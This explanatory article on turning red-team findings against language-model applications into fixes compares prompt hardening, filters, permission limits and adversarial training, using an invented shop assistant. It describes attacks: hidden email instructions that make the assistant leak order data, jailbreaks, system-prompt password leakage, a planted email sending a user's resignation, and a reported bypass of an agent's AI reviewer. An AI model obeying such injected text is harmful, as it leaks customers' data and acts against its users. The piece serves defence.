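# Matching red-team findings to fixes in deployed language-model applications

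## Red-team findings and the places where an application can be changed

Red-teaming a language-model application means deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview for people who build such systems, says this is done because whoever deploys a language model has to make sure that it responds acceptably to any possible input. The practice began in US military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), and the work is still divided between a red team, which plays the adversary, and a blue team, whose job is to close the gaps that the red team finds. People in the field disagree about how the blue team should do this, and much of the disagreement stems from how these applications are built.

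### The parts of an application

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats and defences, defines a large language model (LLM) system as a set of software components that uses an LLM to reach some goal. Besides the model, the system may include a user interface, databases, modules that process input and output, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program calls another.

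The running example is an invented assistant for a shop that reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds. When an email arrives, the shop's software assembles one long text for the model to read. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (whoever runs the application, here the shop). These instructions might be to be polite, discuss only orders, and refund only under certain conditions. The customer's email comes next. The software may also fetch documents that look relevant, such as a page of the returns policy, and add them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

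The model receives all of this as a single string and only produces more text. To issue a refund, it writes a request in an agreed format, which ordinary code recognises and passes to the payment system. Programs that the model can trigger in this way are called its tools. When the tool is an order lookup, the software adds the result to the text and the model continues from there. After a few such rounds, the software sends a reply to the customer or displays it on a page.

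The shop probably did not make the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists five arrangements, from a model the organisation built itself to one that another company runs and the operator reaches through an API. The guide describes using a model run by another company as common, and it warns that a secure, well-tested model reached through an API does not make the whole system secure. It therefore recommends attacking the whole application.

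### What testers do and what they write down

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security, published a draft manual for this work in 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases, which run roughly as follows for the shop. Testers first agree on scope and rules. They then find out what they can about the assistant, such as which family of models it uses, and map every point where text can enter the application. Next, they attack it and check whether a successful attack lasts beyond a single chat session and how much data the attack exposed. Finally, they score the results, write them up, and help turn them into defences.

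Automated tools can run many known attacks against the assistant, but the Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that their results include many false positives, which are attacks that the tool wrongly counts as successes. People therefore have to check the results by hand. This leaves a set of red-team findings, which are recorded cases in which testers, acting as attackers or careless users, made a system fail, together with the steps that reproduce each failure.

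The institute wants the report on a successful attack to include the actual inputs and responses, the preconditions, the route in, why the attack counts as a success, the risk to the system, and whether the operator noticed. To assess severity, the testers first describe what the attack could do to the system, and the managers responsible for the application then judge how much that would harm the business and how likely it is. Findings with the same cause, such as the model following hidden instructions or the application showing data to the wrong user, form a failure class. An incident is a failure that happened in real use rather than in testing.

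### How a finding differs from a software bug

A conventional bug mostly either reproduces or does not. A language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so an attack on it has a success rate. Suppose that testers send the shop the same malicious email fifty times and the assistant leaks order data on seven occasions. The attack success rate is then 14 per cent of attempts. (Some studies count the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker reached the goal, which can give a very different number for the same attack, so a rate means little until one knows what it counts.)

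If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 14 per cent and five tries, that is 53 per cent, so a tester who stopped after five had a nearly even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Repairs are hard to confirm for the same reason. If the shop changes something and the email then fails fifty times out of fifty, the true success rate could still be almost 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is high for an assistant that handles thousands of emails. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore tells testers to set success criteria, and the number of repetitions for them, as part of the exercise.

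Testers also cannot try every possible input to a language model. The same is true of ordinary programs, but a programmer can usually read the code and see which inputs lead to a fault. Nobody can yet do that reliably with the billions of numbers that make up a large model. The institute says that it is difficult to red-team systems that accept natural language exhaustively, and advises testers to choose their targets by the actual risks of the domain. It adds that real attackers may succeed even if the red team finds nothing.

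The most fundamental difference concerns instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains it by comparison with SQL injection, an old and well-understood flaw. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name, and a badly written program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the field's contents as a command.

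A language model has no obvious place for such a fix. It receives the system prompt and the customer's email as one sequence of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the text priority, or mark the email as data. David C thinks these techniques impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one, and that it is "very possible" nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem. He reasons from how models work rather than from measurements, and only testing can show how well the techniques work in practice.

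Jailbreaks and prompt injection are different, although people often use the terms interchangeably, as Moia and colleagues remark. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions; it is indirect when it arrives in an email, web page or file that the model reads. A user who jailbreaks a model is the one misbehaving, but the user may be the victim of an indirect injection.

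This changes what it means to close a finding. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that testers reproduce the recorded attack once the countermeasure is in place, as a software team would with a bug. But this tests the countermeasure against only the recorded attack. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, is a harder test.

### Where each kind of fix acts

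After a red-team finding, an operator can change the application at several points between the customer and the refund. The table lists these points in the order the text reaches them.

| Fix | What it is | Where it acts | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | A limit on who may use a system or one of its features, or on how much they may use it | Before any text gets in | Operator |
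| Filter | A separate rule or classifier that inspects text going into the model or coming out of it and can block it | Just before the model, just after it, or both | Operator or model supplier |
| Prompt hardening | Rewording or restructuring the system prompt so that the model resists misuse | In the text that the model receives | Operator |
| Adversarial training | Further training of a model on attacks that worked, so that it resists them | Inside the model | Whoever can train the model |
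| Permission limit | A limit, enforced outside the model, on the data it can read and the actions it can take | Between the model and its tools and data | Operator |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, uses a different division, putting both user verification and limits on what the model can access under access control. It helps a shop to keep them separate, because user verification restricts customers, while limits on the model restrict the software that serves them. The forum is writing about more serious dangers than wrongful refunds, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, but it notes that some of its measures, including classifiers and user monitoring, may suit companies that build on models developed by others.

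Adversarial training is the fix that most operators cannot carry out themselves. An operator that runs an openly available model on its own machines can train it further, and some suppliers sell limited fine-tuning through their APIs. Otherwise, the operator can report the attack to the model's developer and wait for a fix.

One finding may also call for several changes over time. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests an emergency measure first, then a provisional one, then a more fundamental one. Its options include changes to staff procedures.

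### Five findings from the shop

Suppose that the red team has finished with the shop's assistant and reports five failures.

1. It writes abuse when coaxed. A tester posing as a customer keeps up the pressure until the assistant produces insults that the model's developer forbids. This is a jailbreak.
2. It sends order data to a stranger. An email contains an instruction that a human reader would not notice, and the assistant acts on it. This is indirect prompt injection, and it does damage because the assistant can both read orders and send messages.
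3. It reveals its system prompt, in which somebody at the shop has put a password. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns against exactly this: operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control, and should keep credentials out of it.
4. It invents a refund policy. A tester asks an innocent question about sale items, and the assistant promises terms that the shop has never offered. Nobody attacked anything here.
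5. It shows one customer another's orders. The tester gives an order number that belongs to someone else, and the lookup tool returns the order without checking who is asking.

The last of these is close to an ordinary bug, because the model only passes the request along and the lookup code would be just as faulty behind a web form. Moia and colleagues mention a similar incident in real use, in which a problem with ChatGPT's open-source software dependencies leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details. The contrast between findings and bugs therefore has limits, and a red team that tests a whole application will report some of each.

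Four of the five findings fit entries in the OWASP (2026) list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first and sensitive information disclosure, which covers the fifth finding, is second. Misinformation, which would cover the invented policy, is seventh, and hidden context exposure, which fits the leaked system prompt, is eighth. Jailbreaks have no entry of their own. The ranking is not a count of harm done, since prompt injection comes first despite limited incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine reports that practitioners' worries about information disclosure closely match the record of incidents.

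The shop could fix each of its five findings separately and keep each attack as a permanent test, the procedure NeuralTrust describes in the OWASP manual. David C would have it put most of its effort into containment, which means designing the application so that a manipulated model can do little harm. Others would have the model's developer retrain it on the attacks that worked. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a baseline defence, but concedes that it can turn into a repeated cycle of new attacks and new defences. The shop could also decline to patch. It might decide that insults seen only by the person who worked to extract them are not worth fixing, or that the risk left after any patch is too high and its staff should go back to answering the email.

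## The case for giving each finding its own fix

The simplest argument for matching findings to fixes is that somebody has to make each fix, so choosing one means naming an owner. Writing the five reports doesn't change the shop's assistant. Without named owners, the system prompt's author can assume that the developers will correct the order lookup. The developers can assume that the model's supplier will deal with anything the model does wrong, and the supplier may never hear of the problem.

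Different people would be responsible for fixing each of the shop's findings. Whoever maintains the lookup code has to stop it returning other customers' orders, and whoever keeps the returns policy has to make sure the assistant has the current text. Another company trained the model that produces the insults, so the shop can only work around them or report them.

A single fix for all five findings would probably fail because their causes have so little in common. A filter that looks for attacks would not flag the innocent question that produced the invented refund policy. An instruction to protect customers' data would not stop the lookup code from returning any order whose number it receives. Grouping findings by cause before choosing fixes at least saves the shop from paying for fixes that cannot work.

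A record of which fix addresses which finding also gives the shop something to test later. Lakera's *Remediation Guidance*, written for users of the security vendor's automated red-teaming product, advises replaying the exact conversations in which attacks succeeded, trying related attacks, running a new scan and comparing the results. The record remains useful long after the first repair because the shop will edit its system prompt many times and its supplier will replace the model. If the reason for a sentence in the prompt isn't recorded, someone will eventually delete the sentence as unnecessary.

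*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Mend.io, another security vendor, proposes a stricter test of whether the vulnerable path still exists, even if the recorded attack has stopped working. Suppose the shop tells its assistant never to reveal the password in its system prompt, and the assistant now refuses when the testers replay their attack. The finding passes Lakera's first step but fails Mend.io's test, because the password is still there. Deleting the password would pass both. For a jailbreak, the vulnerable path is the way the model responds to text, which an operator cannot close by rewording the prompt.

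### The published mappings

An operator can start from the 2026 OWASP list, which recommends measures for each of its ten risks. The table gives a selection. Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media report some of these as OWASP's advice, and the rest are one-line summaries from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the list by the software vendor Superblocks.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Measure | Source |
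|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Assume that this will happen; limit what the model may do and where its output can go | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches somebody who should not have it | Filter output, hold less data, narrow what the model can retrieve | Superblocks |
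| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | Give it fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 4. Supply chain | A model or component from outside is faulty or malicious | Check where models come from and vet components | Superblocks |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Somebody manipulates the data that shape the model | Track the origin of data and look for anomalies in training | Superblocks |
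| 6. Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or slows the service | Set a quota for each source of requests | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 7. Misinformation | A wrong answer is credible enough for someone to act on | Ground answers in authoritative, current sources; verify claims before acting | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Users discover instructions or other material meant only for the model | Keep secrets out, and do not rely on this material alone for authorisation | SC Media |
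| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the index that the application searches for documents | Control access to the index and check what it returns | Superblocks |
| 10. Improper output handling | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it | Treat the output as untrusted input | Superblocks |

None of these measures rewords the system prompt, although Superblocks also suggests separating untrusted input from the rest of the text, which comes close. OWASP's preferred measure for prompt injection does not try to stop the model from obeying the injected text. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, likewise recommends enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Prompt injection and excessive agency therefore have nearly the same remedy.

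Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), lists 24 measures and, for each, the risks it can address and who can implement it. Sixteen address particular risks, and nearly all the others, including red teaming and incident response, apply to every risk.

For prompt injection, Google's map lists input checks, output checks, and adversarial training and testing. It lists limits on an agent's permissions under "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data, so the fixes a shop finds depend on how it labels the finding. If the shop files the email with hidden instructions under prompt injection, which is the cause, it will miss the advice to limit permissions that it would have found under rogue actions, which is the effect. OWASP recommends limiting permissions for prompt injection itself, which seems safer because a shop that looks up only one label still finds the advice.

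Google also lists adversarial training and testing as an option for companies that use other people's models, though most of these companies can do only the testing.

Two other public frameworks work in a similar way. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI systems and links mitigations to the techniques they address. NIST AI 600-1, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, covers twelve risks of generative AI and tags each suggested action with the risks it concerns. The invented refund policy fits NIST's category of confabulation, meaning false content that the model presents with confidence. It has no obvious place in ATLAS, because the customer was not an attacker, and Google's map does not list misinformation as a risk.

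OWASP now publishes mappings between its own risks and other frameworks. Its 2026 list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine external frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST AI 600-1, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. An operator that uses any of these should record the edition, because a code can change meaning between editions. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), from a vendor of testing and monitoring software, points out that LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. Anyone who looked up a 2025 LLM06 finding in the 2026 list by its code alone would give it the wrong remedy.

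### Which fix reaches which failure

Most published mappings show only that a measure is relevant to a risk. Before spending money on a fix, the shop needs to know whether it would remove the cause of the failure, make the failure rarer, or do nothing. The answers below are based on where each fix acts. Experiments are needed to measure how much rarer a failure becomes.

| Failure class | Prompt hardening | Filter | Permission limit | Access restriction | Adversarial training | Other repair |
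|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Lowers the rate; the model can still give in | Lowers the rate; can block abuse after the model writes it | Does nothing; an insult needs no tool | Lowers the rate; repeat offenders lose access | Lowers the rate, mainly for attacks like those in training | Prewritten replies remove the cause |
| Hidden instructions obeyed | Lowers the rate; the model still reads the email | Lowers the rate; will miss some instructions | Leaves the cause but removes this harm, if replies can go only to the customer concerned | Lowers the rate, if the shop accepts email only from known customers | Lowers the rate, as for jailbreaks | None known that keeps the assistant reading email freely |
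| Secret in the system prompt | Lowers the rate; the secret is still there | Lowers the rate; may miss an altered copy | Does nothing; the model has already read the secret | Lowers the rate; fewer people can ask | Lowers the rate; the secret is still there | Deleting the secret removes the cause |
| Invented facts | Lowers the rate; the model may admit that it does not know | Lowers the rate only if it compares answers with the policy | Does nothing about the promise, but can block a wrongful refund | Does nothing; honest customers ask | Does nothing; there was no attack to train on | Grounding in a source lowers the rate |
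| Data shown to the wrong user | Lowers the rate at best; the lookup still returns the order | Lowers the rate at best; cannot easily tell whose data it is | Removes the cause; the lookup checks who is asking | Lowers the rate; remaining users can still do it | Does nothing to the lookup code | None needed |
| Runaway cost | Does nothing to the number of requests | Lowers the rate; can reject very long inputs | Lowers the rate; can cap calls to tools | Removes the cause; quotas and spending caps bound the bill | Does nothing to the number of requests | None needed |

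An access restriction suits runaway cost better than any other class of finding, though none of the shop's five findings involves it. Invicti reports that OWASP now calls for spending caps as well as limits on the number of requests, because a single request can be very expensive.

The order lookup is the easiest of the five to repair. The shop changes the code to compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer, then tests the change with two accounts. A few trials are enough because ordinary code gives the same answer each time. With a reworded system prompt, the shop would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to show, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that attacks succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

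The password also has a simple fix. The shop should delete it from the system prompt, change it because the testers and perhaps others have seen it, and keep the new one in the code that calls the payment system. For this class of finding, Lakera recommends instructing the model never to reveal its instructions and filtering the output. That may be reasonable for a prompt that the shop merely prefers to keep private, but it would leave the password in the prompt. Invicti notes that OWASP grades the exposure of hidden context from informational to critical. Once the password is gone, the shop could reasonably decide that a customer who reads the rest of the prompt has done little harm, and close the finding even though the prompt still leaks.

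The refund policy needs grounding, which means the software should retrieve the shop's current policy and instruct the model to answer from it or state that the policy does not settle the question. Lakera similarly recommends having the model cite sources or state its limits, with fact-checking where the stakes are high. Grounding does not remove the cause, since the software may fetch an old page or the model may misread the right one. To be certain of the wording, the shop could have ordinary code display the policy text whenever a customer asks about refunds. Replaying attacks would be pointless for this finding, so the shop needs to retest with everyday questions that have known correct answers.

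Indirect prompt injection is harder to match to a fix. Respan describes a case close to the shop's, in which an extension only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. In Respan's account of the OWASP advice, trusted code should hold the credentials and recheck each privileged request just before carrying it out. The shop's software could accept a reply from the model but send it only to the address on the order, whatever address the model gives. Order data could then no longer reach the stranger by this route. The hidden instruction could still make the assistant give a customer false information or request an undeserved refund, so the shop would need a separate check on refunds.

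Every practical option for the insults only makes them rarer. Prewritten replies would remove the cause, but also most of the reason for having a language model. An output filter is probably the most sensible choice if the shop wants to do anything.

### Tools that turn findings into fixes

Several vendors sell software that chooses the fix automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a product that analyses red-team scan results and recommends settings for the company's filters, such as turning on protection against prompt injection. For the attacks that succeeded, the product also proposes other measures, ranked by effectiveness and feasibility. The customer still has to create the recommended security profiles and attach them to the application by hand.

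Lakera's guidance pairs eight categories of finding with remedies, and for six of them the remedies include adding something to the system prompt. It also recommends settings for the company's own filter, Lakera Guard, for five kinds of finding. Lakera recommends measures besides its filter too. For an assistant that testers can talk into unauthorised discounts, it recommends validating every action in the software behind the model and asking for confirmation of sensitive operations. For leaks of personal data, it suggests filtering, logging and alerts, but does not mention reducing what the model can read. A shop that followed this advice for its order lookup would be trying to catch other customers' data in the model's output, when it could stop the lookup from returning that data.

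Enkrypt AI's *Generate a system prompt for risk mitigation* describes an automated service that takes a summary of red-team results and, optionally, the existing system prompt, and returns an analysis and a new prompt. In the documented example, the analysis lists attack success rates for subjects such as chemistry and illegal weapons. The new prompt contains five groups of rules, each with an example of an unsafe request and a suitable refusal.

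The summary sent to the service lists success rates by subject and attack method but has no field for the conversations. The generated prompt can therefore address what the model discussed, but hardly why the attack succeeded. If the shop's assistant leaked an order because the lookup never checked who was asking, the summary would show a high success rate for data leaks, and the new prompt would presumably tell the model to protect personal data. The service's response also includes no retest results, so the customer has to find out separately whether the new prompt works.

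The case for giving each finding its own fix depends on diagnosing causes, but these tools mostly match remedies to categories. This is quick and gives an operator without a security team somewhere to start. Mend.io, which sells system-prompt hardening, advises teams to treat any AI-suggested fix as unverified, including suggestions from their own tools. That advice seems right for all three products.

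### What Microsoft's and NVIDIA's red teams found

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team and gives some support to the idea that causes differ. For each finding, the team records the system, the actor (an attacker or an ordinary user), the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Keeping the weakness separate from the impact avoids the difficulty with Google's labels, because the shop would record both that the model followed a hidden instruction and that a stranger received an order.

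In one of Microsoft's cases, the cause was outside the model. An application that processed video with generative AI used an outdated video-processing component, which an attacker could exploit to reach internal resources. The fix for such a weakness is to update the component, and a system prompt or classifier would not be a sensible substitute.

Instead of a single round of fixes, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which a team attacks a system, mitigates what it finds and attacks again. They report that Microsoft used this approach for the safety training of its Phi-3 language models. They warn that mitigations can introduce new risks, which is one reason to repeat the tests. They draw on experience inside one company and do not compare the results with those of products repaired in other ways. Microsoft could also retrain Phi-3, whereas most operators cannot retrain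 the models they use.

The NVIDIA AI Red Team's *Practical LLM Security Advice* (2025) covers three common findings, each with its own remedy:

- Some applications run code that the model has written, so an attacker who controls the model's output may be able to run code on the operator's machines. The team recommends avoiding this where possible, for instance by translating the model's answer into a choice from a list of safe functions. If an application really must run generated code, it should do so in an isolated environment.
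- In applications that retrieve documents, the permissions on the documents are often wrong. Users may see material that they could not have opened in the original system, or too many people may be able to add text that the model will later read. The remedy is to carry over each user's permissions and restrict who can write to the collection.
- Some applications display links and images from the model's output automatically. Loading an image from an outside address can carry private data out with the request. The team recommends allowing images only from approved sites and showing users the full address of a link before they follow it.

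Each of these remedies works outside the model, and a web developer would recognise most of them. They support the most convincing form of mapping findings to fixes, in which testers trace a failure to a particular component and its owner changes it. They help less with the shop's insults, where there is no such component to change.

### What the fixes cost

Once the shop knows which fixes could lower the rate, it still has to choose among them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) rates defences against injected prompts by how much they restrict the application and how much work they require. It treats an attack as a sequence of up to seven stages, from getting text into the model to the final harm, and assigns each defence to the stage or stages where it helps. The table shows some of the ratings.

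| Defence | Where it acts | Loss of usability | Effort to deploy | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking off untrusted text or repeating instructions (prompt hardening) | Text around the model | Low | Low | Low |
| Screening input for injected instructions (filter) | Text around the model | Low | Low | High |
| Adversarial training | Inside the model | Low | High | High |
| Tools only as each step needs them (permission limit) | Application design | Medium | High | Medium |
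| Human approval of important actions | Application design | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separate processing of instructions and data | Application design | High | High | Medium |
| Running actions in isolation (permission limit) | Outside the application | High | High | Low |

Brodt and colleagues count only two of these seven defences as prevention: processing instructions and data separately, and running actions in isolation. They class the others as ways to make an attack less likely to succeed. Their main conclusion is that every preventive mechanism significantly reduces usability. Programmable rules in their review complicate this conclusion, because these rules can be preventive if they are strict enough, but they reduce usability by a little or a lot depending on the policy.

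The ratings are judgements that Brodt and colleagues made from a review of published work, and they ran no experiments. They rate prompt hardening as low maintenance because it needs no adaptation to new attacks, but that doesn't mean it will keep working. An operator that chose it for its "low, low, low" ratings would be choosing the least demanding defence without knowing how effective it is.

The conclusion about usability also does not apply to every finding. Brodt and colleagues are concerned with text that manipulates a model, and their trade-off applies to the shop's email because an assistant that can write only to the address on the order cannot help a customer who has changed addresses. But adding the missing check to the order lookup causes rightful customers almost no inconvenience, which is another reason to diagnose the cause before assuming that safety will greatly reduce usability.

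Some attacks pass through several stages, which makes it doubtful that each finding needs exactly one fix. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies and counted at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages. In such an attack, a filter might have kept the attacker's text out, another measure might have kept it from remaining in the application's memory, and a permission limit might have prevented the final harm. This evidence favors giving every finding at least one fix and serious findings several.

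### How many findings operators fix

Cobalt sells penetration tests (commissioned attacks on a client's systems) and reports how often clients resolve the findings. In its 2025 report, clients had resolved 21 per cent of serious findings in language-model applications. The 2026 figure was 38.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for APIs. The median time to fix a language-model finding rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt has a commercial interest in the subject, and its clients chose to pay for a test, so other operators may do better or worse.

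The gap may exist because developers lack standard ways to fix language-model flaws. They have known for decades how to fix a faulty API, but they may not know where to start when an assistant obeys hidden instructions. If so, publishing mappings like OWASP's should help, and the rise from 21 to 38.4 per cent is consistent with that.

The longer repair time does not rule out better repair patterns, although better instructions should make repairs faster. The median time to fix covers only the findings that someone fixed, so it would rise even as clients improved if they once repaired only the easy ones and have now begun on harder ones. The two trends are compatible with better repair patterns but are not much evidence for them.

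Another difficulty is that some of the patterns already exist. NVIDIA's three common findings all have well-understood remedies, and so do the shop's order lookup and password. If half of the serious findings in Cobalt's language-model tests were ordinary faults like these, and clients fixed them as often as they fix API findings but fixed none of the rest, the overall rate would be 38.7 per cent, very close to the 2026 figure. The whole gap would then come from failures peculiar to language models. But if ordinary faults made up most of the findings, clients must be leaving many of them open despite knowing how to repair them. The more likely explanations would then be that nobody owns the faults or that clients have other priorities.

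Even for failures peculiar to language models, a missing repair pattern is only one possible reason a finding stays unresolved. The client may know that the model needs retraining and be waiting for its supplier. It may have made the attack much rarer but be unable to persuade a careful tester that the finding is resolved. It may also have decided that the harm is too small to justify a fix. Unlike the overall percentages, fix rates for each failure class would help separate these explanations. Missing repair patterns probably explain some of the unresolved prompt injections, but they hardly justify failing to add an identity check to a lookup tool.

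## The case against fixing findings one by one

Cobalt counts an unresolved finding as unfinished work, but not everyone would agree, at least about prompt injections and jailbreaks. Some security specialists assume that somebody will deceive the model and would spend the money on limiting the damage. Companies that train models want to add the findings to the training data. Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, argues that most operators gain nothing from patching such findings. The dispute is mainly about the shop's email with hidden instructions and the insults coaxed from its model, and nobody involved defends leaving the order lookup as it is.

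### Limiting the damage instead

OWASP's project leaders favor containment. "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," they write in the 2026 list, as Invicti quotes it. They advise operators to build the system around the model so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. Mend.io notes that the document opens with this advice, and sees it as a change in the job itself after two years in which the industry concentrated on the model.

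David C compares a language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that somebody with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. The shop's assistant fits the description because it can read other people's orders, while the stranger who sent the email cannot. A programmer can repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so an operator can only make the deception rarer or less harmful.

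To estimate the harm, David C says, the operator should imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool that the model can call. At the shop, the attacker could then read any order, write to anyone and issue refunds. The shop could work this out from a list of the assistant's tools, and the answer would be the same whether the red team had found forty successful emails or none. He also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between two developers, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. Under this rule, the assistant could do only what a stranger could do while it was reading that stranger's email.

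One of those developers, Simon Willison, helped coin the term prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the system can read private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. The shop's assistant meets all three. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

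Willison calls catching 95 per cent of attacks with a filter a failing grade in web security. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his blog posts, he says the same of 99 per cent. He was answering an article in *The Economist* that urged AI engineers to copy Victorian bridge builders, who built in spare strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison thinks the comparison does not hold for security, because an attacker will look for the one attempt in a hundred that works.

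If a shop's filter stops 99 per cent of malicious emails and each email is an independent try, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and one who sends 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that recognises one version of an attack may also recognise similar ones. But an attacker who learns from failures could need far fewer than 300. A rule that sends replies only to the address on the order works the same way every time, so repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chance of having a reply sent elsewhere.

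Recent claims about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, count somewhat against this view. In its auto mode, a separate model reviews each action before the agent carries it out. When the feature appeared in March 2026, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, preferred fixed limits on files and network connections because an AI reviewer does not always make the same decision. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says it used findings from internal and outside red-teaming to strengthen the feature. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. Before the end of August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported a researcher's claim that an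 attack on the same safeguard works 80 per cent of the time.

Both figures could be accurate. The 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios, and an attacker needs only one method outside them. This is roughly what supporters of containment would predict, and it is a good reason to keep permission limits even when a filter has done well in a test.

### Why containment still needs findings

An operator who adopts containment is still matching fixes to findings, because a permission limit is itself a fix. By June 2025, for example, Willison could list 17 products in which researchers had reported the kind of data theft he describes. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually with a limit that closed the route through which the data left.

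Limits can also have gaps that their designers do not see. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected its agent's list of permitted sites and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted ones after outside researchers showed that it could leak customer data. Anthropic's tool for opening web pages in Claude had a stricter design from the start, with ordinary code enforcing the rule about which addresses it could visit. A researcher still found an exception to the rule that let personal details out. Anthropic removed the exception and said it had already identified the problem internally. Willison had admired the design, so evidently a careful reader of the rules could miss the gap too.

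Mend.io points out that an operator cannot limit components it does not know about, and believes that very few large companies have a reliable inventory of their AI components and what these can reach. It suggests asking of each component whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. Mend.io sells software for making such inventories, but its advice applies without the software. Red-teamers have to collect much of the same information before they can attack an application, so their report may be the first written record of it that the operator sees.

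Containment changes how the shop would count faults. If testers found twelve emails that got the assistant to send order data to a stranger, a shop fixing findings one by one might try to block all twelve emails. A supporter of containment would record one fault, that the assistant can send order data to strangers. This seems right for the leak, though the same hidden instructions could still produce false replies or undeserved refunds.

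David C also considers the rate at which attacks succeed. He recommends marking outside text as data, which can make injection harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. He wants operators to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack. He puts these measures after secure design, so his disagreement with a team that patches each finding is largely about where to begin.

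### Putting the findings into the model's training

Model developers have a different complaint, that patches around a model leave the weakness inside it. Repairing the model protects every application that uses it, including those whose operators have never hired a red team.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the use of automated attacks to train Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read the user's email. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacking model proposes a piece of text, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises the text and tries again several times before producing a final version. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority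 to those the current version fails to resist.

In one attack on OpenAI's Atlas agent, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that it had retrained the model after its latest round of attacks and had already released the new version to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's best argument for retraining is that the agent reads so many kinds of content. Hostile instructions may appear in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or any web page, so patches for known cases will always miss some attacks. OpenAI also believes it can stay ahead of outsiders because its attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders lack. That advantage is plausible, but the post does not measure it.

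In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the related point that a model trained to avoid hateful or dangerous text could still obey a planted instruction. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary request, and that training gives the model no reason to refuse it. The model has to judge whether the instruction comes from somebody entitled to give it. The researchers see adversarial training as a step towards that judgement, and report that with enough effort it need not make the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

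They also warn against just waiting for more capable models. In some of their tests, models that followed instructions better were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

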